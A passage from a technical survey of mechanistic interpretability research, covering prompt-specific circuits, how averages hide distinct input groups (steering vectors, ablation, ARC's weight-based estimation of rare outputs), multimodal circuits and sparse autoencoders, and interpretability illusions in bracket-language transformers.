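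The GPT-2 study had combined locating components with describing what they compute, and this result separates the two. The tools for locating components worked in a large model, but the description of what they compute was reliable only on the inputs it was based on. The researchers had also made the task easier by choosing six subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

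A circuit for a whole template is an average over many prompts, so it can hide differences between groups of prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. The method also recovers some of the information passed between components, which an ordinary circuit diagram leaves out.

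It starts from the way an attention head decides where to attend. Let $x_d$ be the model's internal state at the current token and $x_s$ its state at an earlier one. The head's score for attending from one to the other, before it compares the options, is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)\,(v_k\cdot x_s),$$

where the directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and the strengths $\sigma_k$ come from the head's weights. A pair of tokens gets a high score when their states match along one or more pairs of directions. Each state is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so the researchers can find out which component supplied the match and in which direction. They call each such contribution a signal. They remove the most important signals one by one until the head no longer attends to the token, and the removed signals become part of the circuit. They then repeat the process for the components that sent them.

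Franco and colleagues applied this to indirect-object sentences with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the recipient's name came first or second, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small groups that corresponded to the wording.

One of GPT-2's name mover heads copied the recipient's name in both groups, but the signals it received in each were very different and pointed in partly opposite directions. When the recipient came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four heads marked "Kelly" with a feature that the researchers describe as the second item in a parallel pair, and the name mover responded to that feature. This method could not work when the recipient came first, and the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure.

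This algorithm differs from removing the repeated name, or at least adds to it. A rule that picks the second name in a pair is right for only half of a balanced set of sentences, so the model needs other cues to determine when to apply it. The descriptions of the signals warrant caution. A language model wrote them from examples, and another judged them. About 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had a description that passed a statistical test, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B. The method also does not trace what led an MLP to send a signal.

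The researchers found a similar pattern across languages. In the multilingual model mGPT, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. Average differences between the languages' circuits correlated with differences in their grammar at 0.83, but this is suggestive at best because four languages give only six pairs to compare.

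### Common words and rare words

Franco and colleagues show that the same components can carry different information, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections did the same thing in their copying task. They gave a model five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of five sets, which were four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and a control set that followed natural frequencies. They ran three searches for each set in each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

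Most of the variation that made the circuits look specialised came from the search itself. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from different bands shared only 37% of their combined connections on average, while two circuits from separate samples of the same band shared only 39%. The difference between bands was small but statistically reliable. When a model has several routes that can do the same job, small differences in the sample can determine which ones the search keeps.

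The researchers then tested whether the connections found only for one band helped that band more than the others. When they added these connections to the ones all the circuits shared, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the band itself. In the four larger models, they also copied the internal state from a prompt with common words into a prompt with rare ones, and the reverse. The model gave the answer from the copied state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

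Individual circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. This is probably because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. In a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better than the rare-word ones.

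Word frequency did have one effect inside the models. Their predictions settled about 61% to 72% of the way through the layers with common words, but 78% to 90% of the way through with rare words. The circuits showed the same delay, so the same computation may take longer to reach a clear answer when the words are rare. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not identify the cause.

A finding of "no difference" means little unless the test could have detected one. To check whether theirs could, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only copying and ablating MLPs damaged only recall, so the researchers knew the two rules used different parts of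 the network.

They ran their usual search and tests on those six models. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined connections, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two separate mechanisms when they exist, at least in an easy case. Mechanisms in a pretrained model may overlap much more than attention heads and MLPs do here.

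The negative result is also limited to one family of models and two simple tasks, and the main comparison left out the rarest words. The tests could miss an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points, depending on the model. The search keeps or drops each connection at all tokens at once, and it doesn't examine the separate features inside a component, where Franco and colleagues found their differences.

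### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies changed different features of the prompt, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether changing the prompt changes the mechanism. Both include Pythia-160M, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. One study replaced common words with rare ones, which leaves the structure of a copying task intact. The other reversed two names, which changes the cues that identify the answer, since a rule about the second name in a pair helps only when the recipient comes second. A model could easily use one mechanism for all word frequencies and several for different sentence structures.

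Bayat Makou and colleagues compared only connections, while Franco and colleagues also compared the signals they carry. If a head receives a different signal through the same connection, only the second comparison will show it. The experiments that swapped internal states partly make up for this in the case of word frequency, because they replaced the signals along with everything else and the model still gave the right answer.

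Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group of prompts works on another, which weakens their case. Some of their groups might therefore resemble the frequency bands, where different parts do the same job. This seems more likely for the many small wording groups in Pythia than for the two name orders in GPT-2. The signals for the two name orders appear to have different meanings, and one of them could not identify the recipient in the other order. A direct test would be to give the name mover head the signals from the other name order and see whether it copies the wrong name. Real differences between groups are plausible, since most of the circuits Rai and colleagues found transferred in only one direction between variants of a task.

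The results are compatible on the evidence so far. Franco and colleagues add that finding the same components in two circuits doesn't show that the circuits perform the same computation. This weakens the reassuring result from the sentences with a repeated Mary, where the new circuits reused every component, because those components may have been responding to different signals.

### What narrow prompts can hide

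Some researchers object to studying a real language model on a narrow set of prompts because of superposition, in which multiple features share a neuron or head. Such prompts activate only a few of these features, so the neuron or head looks simpler than it is.

Suppose a neuron's activation is $r + 0.9f$, where $r$ is 1 when a name repeats and $f$ is 1 when the text contains a chess move, and each is otherwise 0. The indirect-object sentences never mention chess, so $f$ is always 0. "Detects repeated names" therefore describes the neuron perfectly on these sentences, and testing more of them could not reveal that it also responds to chess moves. In a collection of text with ten chess moves for every repeated name, the same description would account for only one in eleven of the neuron's activations.

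An informal early investigation of arithmetic at Anthropic ran into this problem. Clear patterns soon appeared when the researchers looked only at arithmetic expressions. But on the full range of training text, the components that had seemed to do arithmetic also did other things, often as their main role. The initial explanation was misleading as well as incomplete, and being misleading is the more serious fault for anyone who wants to know whether a model will be safe on new inputs. This objection applies especially to indirect-object sentences, because text in exactly that form is a small and untypical part of GPT-2's training data.

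One proposed alternative is to train a small model on only the narrow task and explain that model instead. Researchers can then study the model on everything it was trained to do, and it has no unrelated circuits to account for. The explanation is more likely to be true of that model, but it may not be true of any other. The earlier comparison between modular addition and arithmetic in language models shows how much a small model's method can differ from a language model's.

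Defenders of narrow prompts reply that these prompts are a reasonable place to start, just as someone trying to understand a complicated program would watch it run on a few examples before trying to describe everything it could do. Sometimes the narrow behaviour is also what needs explaining, for instance when a deployed model does something strange on one kind of request, and studying a toy model can't explain it. Some components may also have one main role even on varied text. Induction heads appear to be an example, though the evidence comes mostly from informal inspection.

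The narrow account is still difficult to generalize. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point to connections that the model doesn't need and that exist only because its features overlap. An explanation of one prompt can ignore most of these connections because the features at one end are inactive. In an account of the whole model, they all appear at once and are hard to tell apart from the useful ones. Olah and colleagues turned to explaining single prompts, such as 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, mainly to avoid this problem.

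The tests of the indirect-object circuit partly support both sides. The failures with kisses and necklaces seem to come from components that are inactive on most of the sentences, as the superposition argument predicts. But the heads in the circuit remained important when the sentences changed. Franco and colleagues also offer a way to combine the two approaches. They found their signals on the narrow prompts but based the descriptions on examples from a broad collection of text. Their labels, such as "the second item in a parallel pair", are more general than anything in the three-step algorithm and are not specific to people's names.

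## Inputs that fall into separate groups

Many interpretability methods rely on averages, which are informative when most values lie near the average. If the data fall into separate groups (the statistical sense of "multimodal"), there may be no values near it. For example, GPT-2's circuits for indirect-object sentences formed two groups, one for each order of the names, and an average over all the sentences would have described neither group well.

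Suppose a value $x$ inside a network is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. A researcher who knows only these two numbers might assume that $x$ follows a Gaussian distribution, with most values fairly close to 0. This assumption leads to wrong predictions about the next layer. A unit that computes $\max(0, x)$ has an average output of 0.5, because it outputs 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, but a Gaussian would give an average of 0.399. A unit that computes $\max(0, x-1)$ outputs 0 on every input, but with a Gaussian it would be active 16% of the time and have an average output of 0.083.

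### Effects that cancel

Averages can also make a circuit search miss important components. If an attention head adds 2 to the right answer's score on half the inputs and subtracts 2 on the other half, it strongly affects every answer. But its average effect is 0, so a search that ranks components by average effect discards it.

*AtP* (2024), which describes a fast approximation to activation patching, measures this problem with a cancellation ratio. If $I(x)$ is a component's effect on input $x$, the ratio is

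$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x I(x)\right|}{\sum_x |I(x)|}.$$

The ratio is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely, as they do for this head. Effects often cancelled on the indirect-object sentences. The method therefore averages the absolute values of the effects, although the paper does not measure how much this improves the search.

Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes connections that help at one token and hurt at another. A search that adds up a connection's scores over all tokens can therefore rank an important connection last. The paper compared rankings with and without this cancellation and found that they differed significantly among the most important components.

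Ignoring the signs keeps these components in the circuit, but it also gives a head that always adds 2 the same score as a head that adds 2 on one group and subtracts 2 on the other. To tell the two heads apart, a researcher needs a separate average for each group.

### Ablation, compression and steering

Mean ablation would set $x$ to 0, a value the rest of the network never normally receives. A later layer might compute $|x|$, for instance by adding $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. This sum is 1 on every real input but 0 after the ablation. The ablation may therefore change the network's output, even though $|x|$ normally carries no information about the input. Replacing $x$ with its value on another input avoids this problem, because that value is always +1 or −1.

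Principal component analysis compresses activations to the directions in which they vary most. It uses only variances and covariances, so it can miss groups completely. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) uses a dataset that shows why. It has four round clusters, centred on the corners of a square at (±0.5, ±0.5), and clusters at opposite corners belong to the same class. The variance is 0.3 in every direction, of which 0.25 comes from the distance between clusters and 0.05 from the spread within them. Principal component analysis therefore gives the same result for these four clusters as for one round cloud with the same variance.

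Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, also depend on averages. Researchers usually calculate one by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts, such as harmless ones, from the average on another, such as harmful ones. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) explains that this is the best way to move one set of activations onto the other if each forms a single bell-shaped cloud and the two differ only in their means. For other cases, it describes each set as a mixture of several clouds and lets the steering direction depend on the input.

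*MAST* (2026) reports a clear case of separate clusters in a model that takes images and text. On all four visual tasks, the average steering vector fell in the empty region between the clusters. Its similarity to the individual clusters averaged 0.65 for counting, 0.58 for spatial relations, 0.42 for distance and 0.36 for depth, where 1 is a perfect match. The distance and depth scores are no higher than the 0.45 similarity between each of five equally long vectors at right angles to one another and their average.

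A single vector can still work for several groups if the intended change is the same in all of them. For example, polite English and polite French might be far apart in activation space while the step from rude to polite is the same in both. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering was more successful when the differences between pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions. It also found signs that the strength of the steering doesn't have to match a complicated distribution with several groups. Researchers can therefore check whether these differences point in similar directions before dividing the data.

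### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which released *AlgZoo*, has also estimated the average outputs of much larger networks from their weights, without running them on sample inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this by starting from a description of the inputs and working out the distribution of activations in each layer.

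The algorithm describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix transforms the cumulants of each order separately, by a simple rule. The nonlinear step mixes the orders, so the algorithm has to cut the calculation off at some maximum order. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general approach as alternating between exact steps and simplifying steps. The simplifying steps can lose information about separate groups.

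The value that is always +1 or −1 shows how much they can lose. Its third-order cumulant is 0, as for a bell curve, and its fourth-order cumulant $\kappa_4$ is −2. For a unit that computes $\max(0, x-a)$, the fourth-order correction to the average output is

$$\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\,(a^2-1)\,\varphi(a),$$

where $\varphi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$. For $a = 0$, this adds 0.033. For $a = 1$, it adds nothing, because $a^2 - 1$ is zero. Sixth-order corrections help only a little more:

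| Description of $x$ | Average of $\max(0,x)$ | Average of $\max(0,x-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.399 | 0.083 |
| With the fourth-order correction | 0.432 | 0.083 |
| With the sixth-order correction as well | 0.459 | 0.073 |
| Two separate groups | 0.5 | 0 |
| True value | 0.5 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using inputs that follow a bell curve in every dimension, with no groups, and networks with random weights. In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, their best algorithms were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers of the same width, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

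The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Sampling 5,695 inputs will almost always miss an event that happens once in 500,000. With about the same amount of computation, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities in that range with an error of less than 30%.

Random weights help because the sum of many independent values has a distribution close to a bell curve, even if each value is always +1 or −1. This advantage can disappear when inputs fall into separate groups. If 1,000 values all switch together between +1 and −1 depending on the input's group, any weighted sum of them still takes only two values.

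Training causes a separate problem. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. Training can cause trouble even when the inputs don't fall into groups, as the networks in *AlgZoo* show. Their inputs also come from a bell curve, but ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. Depth is also an obstacle, even with random weights. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, starting with networks that have eight hidden layers.

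ARC's earlier work on language models used trained transformers but unnatural text. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often models with one, two or four layers would predict a particular token whose probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used eight input distributions, including strings of English words and fragments of Python code, but chose each token independently of the others, so the text had none of the dependence between words that distinguishes a recipe from a contract. Methods that searched for inputs that made the rare prediction more likely generally did better than methods that fitted a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extrapolated from it. Both did better than plain sampling.

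The more sophisticated extrapolation method split the activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can bias the estimates, because uncorrelated parts can still be dependent unless they are jointly Gaussian.

When inputs fall into separate groups, assuming that conditions are independent can cause enormous errors. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an event that requires three independent conditions. If each has a probability of one in a million, the combined probability is $10^{-18}$. Knowing that the conditions are independent lets a researcher estimate this from about 3 million samples instead of $10^{18}$. But if all three hold on the same small group of inputs and nowhere else, the combined probability is one in a million, which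 is a trillion times as high.

### Treating each group separately

Fischer and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that a simple description can work for trained networks if it gives each group its own mean and covariance. They carried each of their four clusters through a network separately and combined the results at the end. The predicted distribution of outputs was close to the actual one, although the errors grew slightly with depth and were larger for trained networks than for random ones.

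Fischer and colleagues also described the same data with only two groups, one per class. In this description, both classes have a mean of zero and differ only in the direction they are stretched. Networks trained from either description reached at least 91% accuracy. But when the researchers switched from two groups to four during training, the weights began changing about as fast as they had at the start. The two descriptions had led to different solutions, and ordinary training on individual examples tended to produce the four-group one. A description with too few groups could therefore predict good performance but misrepresent how the network achieves it.

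In another dataset, the two classes had the same mean and covariance. A model that used only these statistics did no better than guessing, while ordinary networks reached at least 96% accuracy. Adding third-order cumulants in the first layer closed most of the gap.

The simple description did not always do worse on richer images. On handwritten digits, with one group per digit, its accuracy was about 91%, compared with at least 94% for ordinary training. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it did slightly better than ordinary training, at 37.6% compared with 34.8%, though both scores are low for that dataset. Fischer and colleagues explain that fully connected networks with many inputs mostly use means and covariances, and so miss much of the structure in photographs. Convolutional networks do far better on photographs and probably use more of that structure, so the simple description may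 not fit them as well.

Nobody can write down the input distribution for a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that researchers have to measure, for example, how many people ask for homework help and how many for relationship advice. It proposes fitting a distribution to real prompts, then calculating from the weights what the model does on that distribution. It argues that learning about the prompts from samples is safe because the process that generates them, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to us. ARC has spent very little time on this problem. Its published methods work for wide random networks with normally distributed inputs and, less well, for small transformers with independent input tokens.

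### Images and captions

When a model takes both images and text, researchers know at least one way to divide its inputs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. Training brings the outputs for an image and its caption closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Yet *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) notes that in models of this kind, images and texts occupy separate cone-shaped regions. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

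The gap can persist because the right caption only has to be closer to the image than the other captions are. In a model with two dimensions, a dog photo might be at (3, 1), a cat photo at (3, −1), the caption "dog" at (−3, 1) and the caption "cat" at (−3, −1). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. The dog photo scores −8 with "dog" and −10 with "cat", so the model picks the right caption. But the dog photo scores +8 with the cat photo, so it is much closer to a photo of the wrong animal than to its own caption. The average of all four points is (0, 0), in the empty space between the photos and the captions.

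*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in very different forms. One responds to a photo of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and a drawing of Spider-Man. The neuron is in CLIP's image network and receives the word as a picture, so this doesn't mean that it bridges the modality gap. But one neuron can respond to several visually distinct groups of inputs with a common theme. Someone who saw only this neuron's top photographs would have missed the written word, so the researchers also generated separate images for different aspects of a neuron, such as faces, logos and text.

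OpenAI found that different forms of a concept could also affect CLIP's answers. A finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", and adding those characters to a picture of a dog could make CLIP label it a piggy bank. But not every concept had its own neuron. CLIP could often recognise photos of San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron.

### The same task in two modalities

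More recent models answer questions about images in words. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of tokens, which a language model processes together with the text of the question. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits for images and text in three such models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. It used five tasks, including counting objects, arithmetic and naming the country where a landmark is located. Each task presented the same information as an image and as text, such as a picture of several fruits and a list of their names.

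For each version, they selected the smallest circuit that accounted for over 80% of the model's performance and divided it into three parts, which process the data (the picture or the list), process the question and produce the answer. They measured overlap as the share of the two circuits' combined components that appeared in both, adjusted so that 0 was the overlap expected by chance. Overlap was close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the answer. The overall average was 18%, even though the question was almost the same in both versions.

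The study of common and rare words showed that low overlap alone is weak evidence of different mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues therefore exchanged parts of the circuits between modalities. When they exchanged the parts for the question or the answer, the circuits still worked well, so different components were doing much the same job. When they exchanged the data parts, faithfulness fell to the level of randomly chosen components. The data test was less precise because a word in a list has no exact counterpart among the patches of an image, so they had to ignore where in the data each component was active.

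The models were usually more accurate on the text versions. Based on the circuits, one possible reason is that the image activations gradually became more similar to those for the equivalent text, but mostly in later layers, after the model had already passed the information to the question and answer tokens. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues copied the image activations from later layers back into earlier ones. Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. The same procedure helped less on text in about 79% of cases, so the extra processing alone probably does not explain the improvement. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on one task to 17.8 on another, and the researchers chose the layers that worked best for each.

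### Sparse autoencoders on images and text

If the modalities share concepts, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should ideally have one "dog" latent that is active for both a photo of a dog and its caption. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard SAEs tend to learn a split dictionary, in which many latents are active for only one modality. In a completely split dictionary, an image and its caption share no active latents, even when the model has aligned them.

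The two-dimensional example suggests why. An SAE could describe each animal with a shared latent in the direction (0, 1) or (0, −1), plus a latent for the modality. Every input would then need two active latents, whereas a split dictionary, with a separate latent for each of the four points, needs only one per input. SAE training rewards having few active latents, so it favours the split dictionary even though the shared one describes the content better. The 2026 paper addresses this by training the SAE to use the same groups of latents for matching images and captions.

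*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found split dictionaries in CLIP and three similar models, but also that choosing latents differently can recover shared ones. Its method, matching pursuit, selects one latent at a time, subtracts that latent's contribution and looks for the best match to what remains. Subtracting the modality from the dog photo at (3, 1) and the dog caption at (−3, 1) leaves (0, 1) for both. In the paper's illustration, a zebra photo and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may first activate separate latents and then a shared one for "zebra". So the shared concepts were present in these models, but the standard SAEs had missed them.

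SAEs have also found shared features in language models that accept images. *Line of Sight* (2025) cites earlier work on Anthropic's Claude, in which an SAE trained only on text had a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that also responded to pictures of it. This is encouraging because the SAE's training could not have taught it to link the two modalities. *Line of Sight* trained its own SAEs on an even mixture of image and text tokens from openly available models, to find image-specific features as well. A few shared concepts are still compatible with the finding by Nikankin and colleagues that models process the data from each modality mostly separately.

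### Finding the groups

One remedy is to divide the inputs into groups first and explain each group separately. This gives exact answers for the value that is always +1 or −1, and it reveals the head whose effects cancel. Dividing the inputs is easy with images and captions, or with labeled digits, but most text has no labels marking which inputs a model processes in the same way.

Clustering the activations can suggest groups, but there may be no natural boundaries between them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compared circuits for nine templates of the greater-than task and found that they formed a continuum, so any division into groups would be partly arbitrary.

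Small groups are easy to miss. If a group makes up one in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no prompts from it. Dividing the data also leaves fewer examples for each estimate. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, a full covariance matrix contains about 8.4 million separate numbers, and each group would need its own matrix. The shortage of examples may be less of a problem in practice, because in *MAST* 17 directions accounted for at least 90% of the variation in steering vectors within each cluster.

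Groups of inputs that look different may not need separate explanations at every stage of processing. Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest that images and text need separate explanations while the model processes the data, but that one explanation might cover both once the model reaches the question.

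## Inputs built by combining parts

Dividing inputs into groups works only when there are few groups. When inputs consist of parts that combine freely, every combination could need its own explanation. For example, if a form has ten slots and each slot takes one of 20 fillers, there are $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$, possible forms. Running a network on all of them would take about four months at a million forms a second.

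The explanation can still be short. If the network gives each filler in each slot a fixed score and adds up the ten scores, a table of 10 × 20 = 200 numbers predicts its output on every form. If fillers also affect one another in pairs, there are 45 pairs of slots with 400 combinations each, which adds 18,000 numbers. Explanations get long when the parts interact, and the interactions are also easy to miss in a random test:

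| What affects the output | Numbers this adds to the explanation | Chance that 1,000 random forms include a given combination |
|---|---|---|
| Each slot separately | 200 | Almost 100% |
| Pairs of slots | 18,000 | 92% |
| Groups of three slots | 960,000 | 12% |
| All ten slots at once, with no pattern | About $10^{13}$ | 1 in 10 billion |

Combining parts makes it impossible to check an explanation on every input, but it doesn't by itself make the explanation long. Experiments are needed to find out how much the parts interact inside a real network, and many of those experiments use brackets.

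### Simplified models of bracket languages

In a Dyck language, a string of brackets is valid if every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type and no pairs cross. Pairs can nest, so "({})" is valid, but "({)}" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be far back.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They then measured how often the models predicted the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. There were three kinds of test sequence:

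- Seen structures have an arrangement of opening and closing brackets that occurred in training, but with different types. "({})" and "{()}" have the same structure.
- Unseen structures have a new arrangement with no more than ten levels. One test set contained sequences of up to 32 tokens, and another contained longer ones.
- Unseen depths have more nesting than the training data, up to 20 levels.

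The models were perfect on seen structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate on unseen depths.

The networks appeared to use a simple algorithm in which the first layer computes each bracket's depth and the second attends to the latest opening bracket at the right depth. Researchers often support an account like this with a simplified picture of the activations, such as a plot of the two or three directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues tested such pictures by simplifying only the numbers that determine where the second layer attends and comparing the modified network's predictions with the original's.

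A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 directions made almost the same predictions as the original on seen structures. On unseen structures, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly always right. Replacing the activations with the centres of a few clusters had a similar effect. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, which the original handled well. Anyone who relied on these simplifications would have underestimated the original model.

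The errors suggest a reason. Whether a bracket's depth is odd or even is one of the most prominent features in the activations. The simplified models kept this feature but blurred the exact depth. As a result, when they attended to the wrong bracket, it was usually an even number of positions away from the right one. Knowing only whether the depth is odd or even is probably enough for short, familiar sequences, which contain fewer wrong brackets.

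Another simplification failed in the opposite direction. The original model gives most of its attention to one bracket and spreads the rest. When the researchers gave all the attention to the top-scoring bracket, the simplified model agreed closely with the original except on unseen depths. There, the simplified model was slightly more accurate, because the original gives too much attention to other brackets. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit outperformed GPT-2 for a similar reason.

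Unseen structures are the norm. Ten pairs of brackets can form 16,796 structures, even before counting the choice of bracket types. When Friedman and colleagues drew new sequences from the training distribution, almost all had unseen structures, and the simplified models did about as badly on them as on the longer unseen structures. The seen structures were the unusual set, with no sequence longer than 30 tokens. An ordinary random sample would therefore have exposed this failure, and only the failures at greater depth required a deliberate test of depth.

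Fitting the simplification to more varied sequences might help. The researchers chose the directions using 1,000 training sequences, none deeper than ten levels. But they warn that a network can represent an important feature so weakly that it accounts for little of the variation, and the simplification then drops it even when the data include it.

### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers that predicted the next character in Java functions with at most three levels of brackets. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions, but agreement did not drop noticeably on Java functions with deeper brackets. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also helps to indicate which bracket comes next. If so, this failure was milder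 on the more natural data because the model did not depend on exact depth.

The drop in other languages was largest where the model needed one precise piece of information from earlier in the text, such as a closing bracket or a repeated variable name, and smaller for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one attention head in particular reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The head seems to be an induction head, so even this well-understood mechanism depends on details that the simplification leaves out.

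### What one part of the network can show

In Friedman and colleagues' models, attention pointed to the right bracket most of the time. But Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can handle a bracket language for inputs of any length while its second layer attends equally to every earlier token.

This works because matching brackets can cancel. Suppose the first layer turns each opening bracket into a vector that depends on its type and depth, and turns its closing partner into the negative of that vector. Write $r$ for round brackets, $c$ for curly ones and a subscript for the depth. After "({}(", the vectors add up to

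$$r_1 + c_2 - c_2 + r_2 = r_1 + r_2.$$

Only the unclosed brackets remain. The current depth is 2, so the MLP can read from $r_2$ that the next closing bracket must be round. Attention is spread equally for every input, so the attention pattern shows nothing about how the model solves the task.

Wen and colleagues proved that, if the first layer passes on only type and depth, a model that predicts perfectly at every length must make matching pairs cancel in this way. Many attention patterns meet that condition, and the patterns also varied widely in practice. The researchers trained models from 40 random starting points on short sequences with two types of bracket, and all were at least 97% accurate. On one sequence of 16 brackets, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely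 random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer by hand, the difference fell to 0.24, so most of the variety depended on leaving the first layer free.

They also proved that setting some weights to zero in a large enough transformer with random weights can very probably turn it into close copies of two smaller transformers that do different things. This holds even if any one chosen weight matrix must be the same in both copies. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, and ordinary training may rarely produce them.

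These results count against methods that look at one head or one matrix at a time, but Wen and colleagues say they don't conflict with attempts to work out a whole circuit. Their own analysis of the whole network helped predict how models would handle longer inputs. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, models were more accurate when matching pairs cancelled more completely, a property that can't be seen in an attention pattern. Adding a training penalty for incomplete cancellation also improved accuracy.

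### Predicting the rule for unseen structures

Attention patterns can still be informative when researchers compare many models. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge sequences of round brackets. Every training sequence either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. The models followed different rules on new inputs. The sequence ")(" distinguishes the two rules because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

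On sequences like this, most models followed one rule or the other. A few accepted any sequence that started with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on that rule in training, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the invalid training sequences. Li and colleagues suspect the rule was left over from early training and that the models suppressed it only on familiar inputs.

Some models had a head that, on familiar sequences, clearly separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the positions where they did not. These models usually applied the nesting rule to new sequences. The researchers found a similar clue in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. It could do this by always moving the first auxiliary verb or by moving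 the one in the main clause. A model's attention to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted which rule it would apply to new kinds of sentences.

Ablation was a poor guide to the role of the attention heads. When Li and colleagues made all the heads in the bracket models attend equally to every earlier token, accuracy on familiar sequences fell by only 0.6% on average. The effect on new sequences was often large, and its correlation with the effect on familiar ones was just 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar sequences would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered. On new data, ablation damaged the nesting rule in models with one type of head and strengthened it in models with another. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

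The researchers suggest that a model has backup routes that work on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. That would explain why an ablation that doesn't hurt performance is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. However, they could tell which patterns were informative because they had hundreds of models and knew the possible rules in advance, and researchers studying a single large language model have neither advantage.

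### Circuits that change between subtasks

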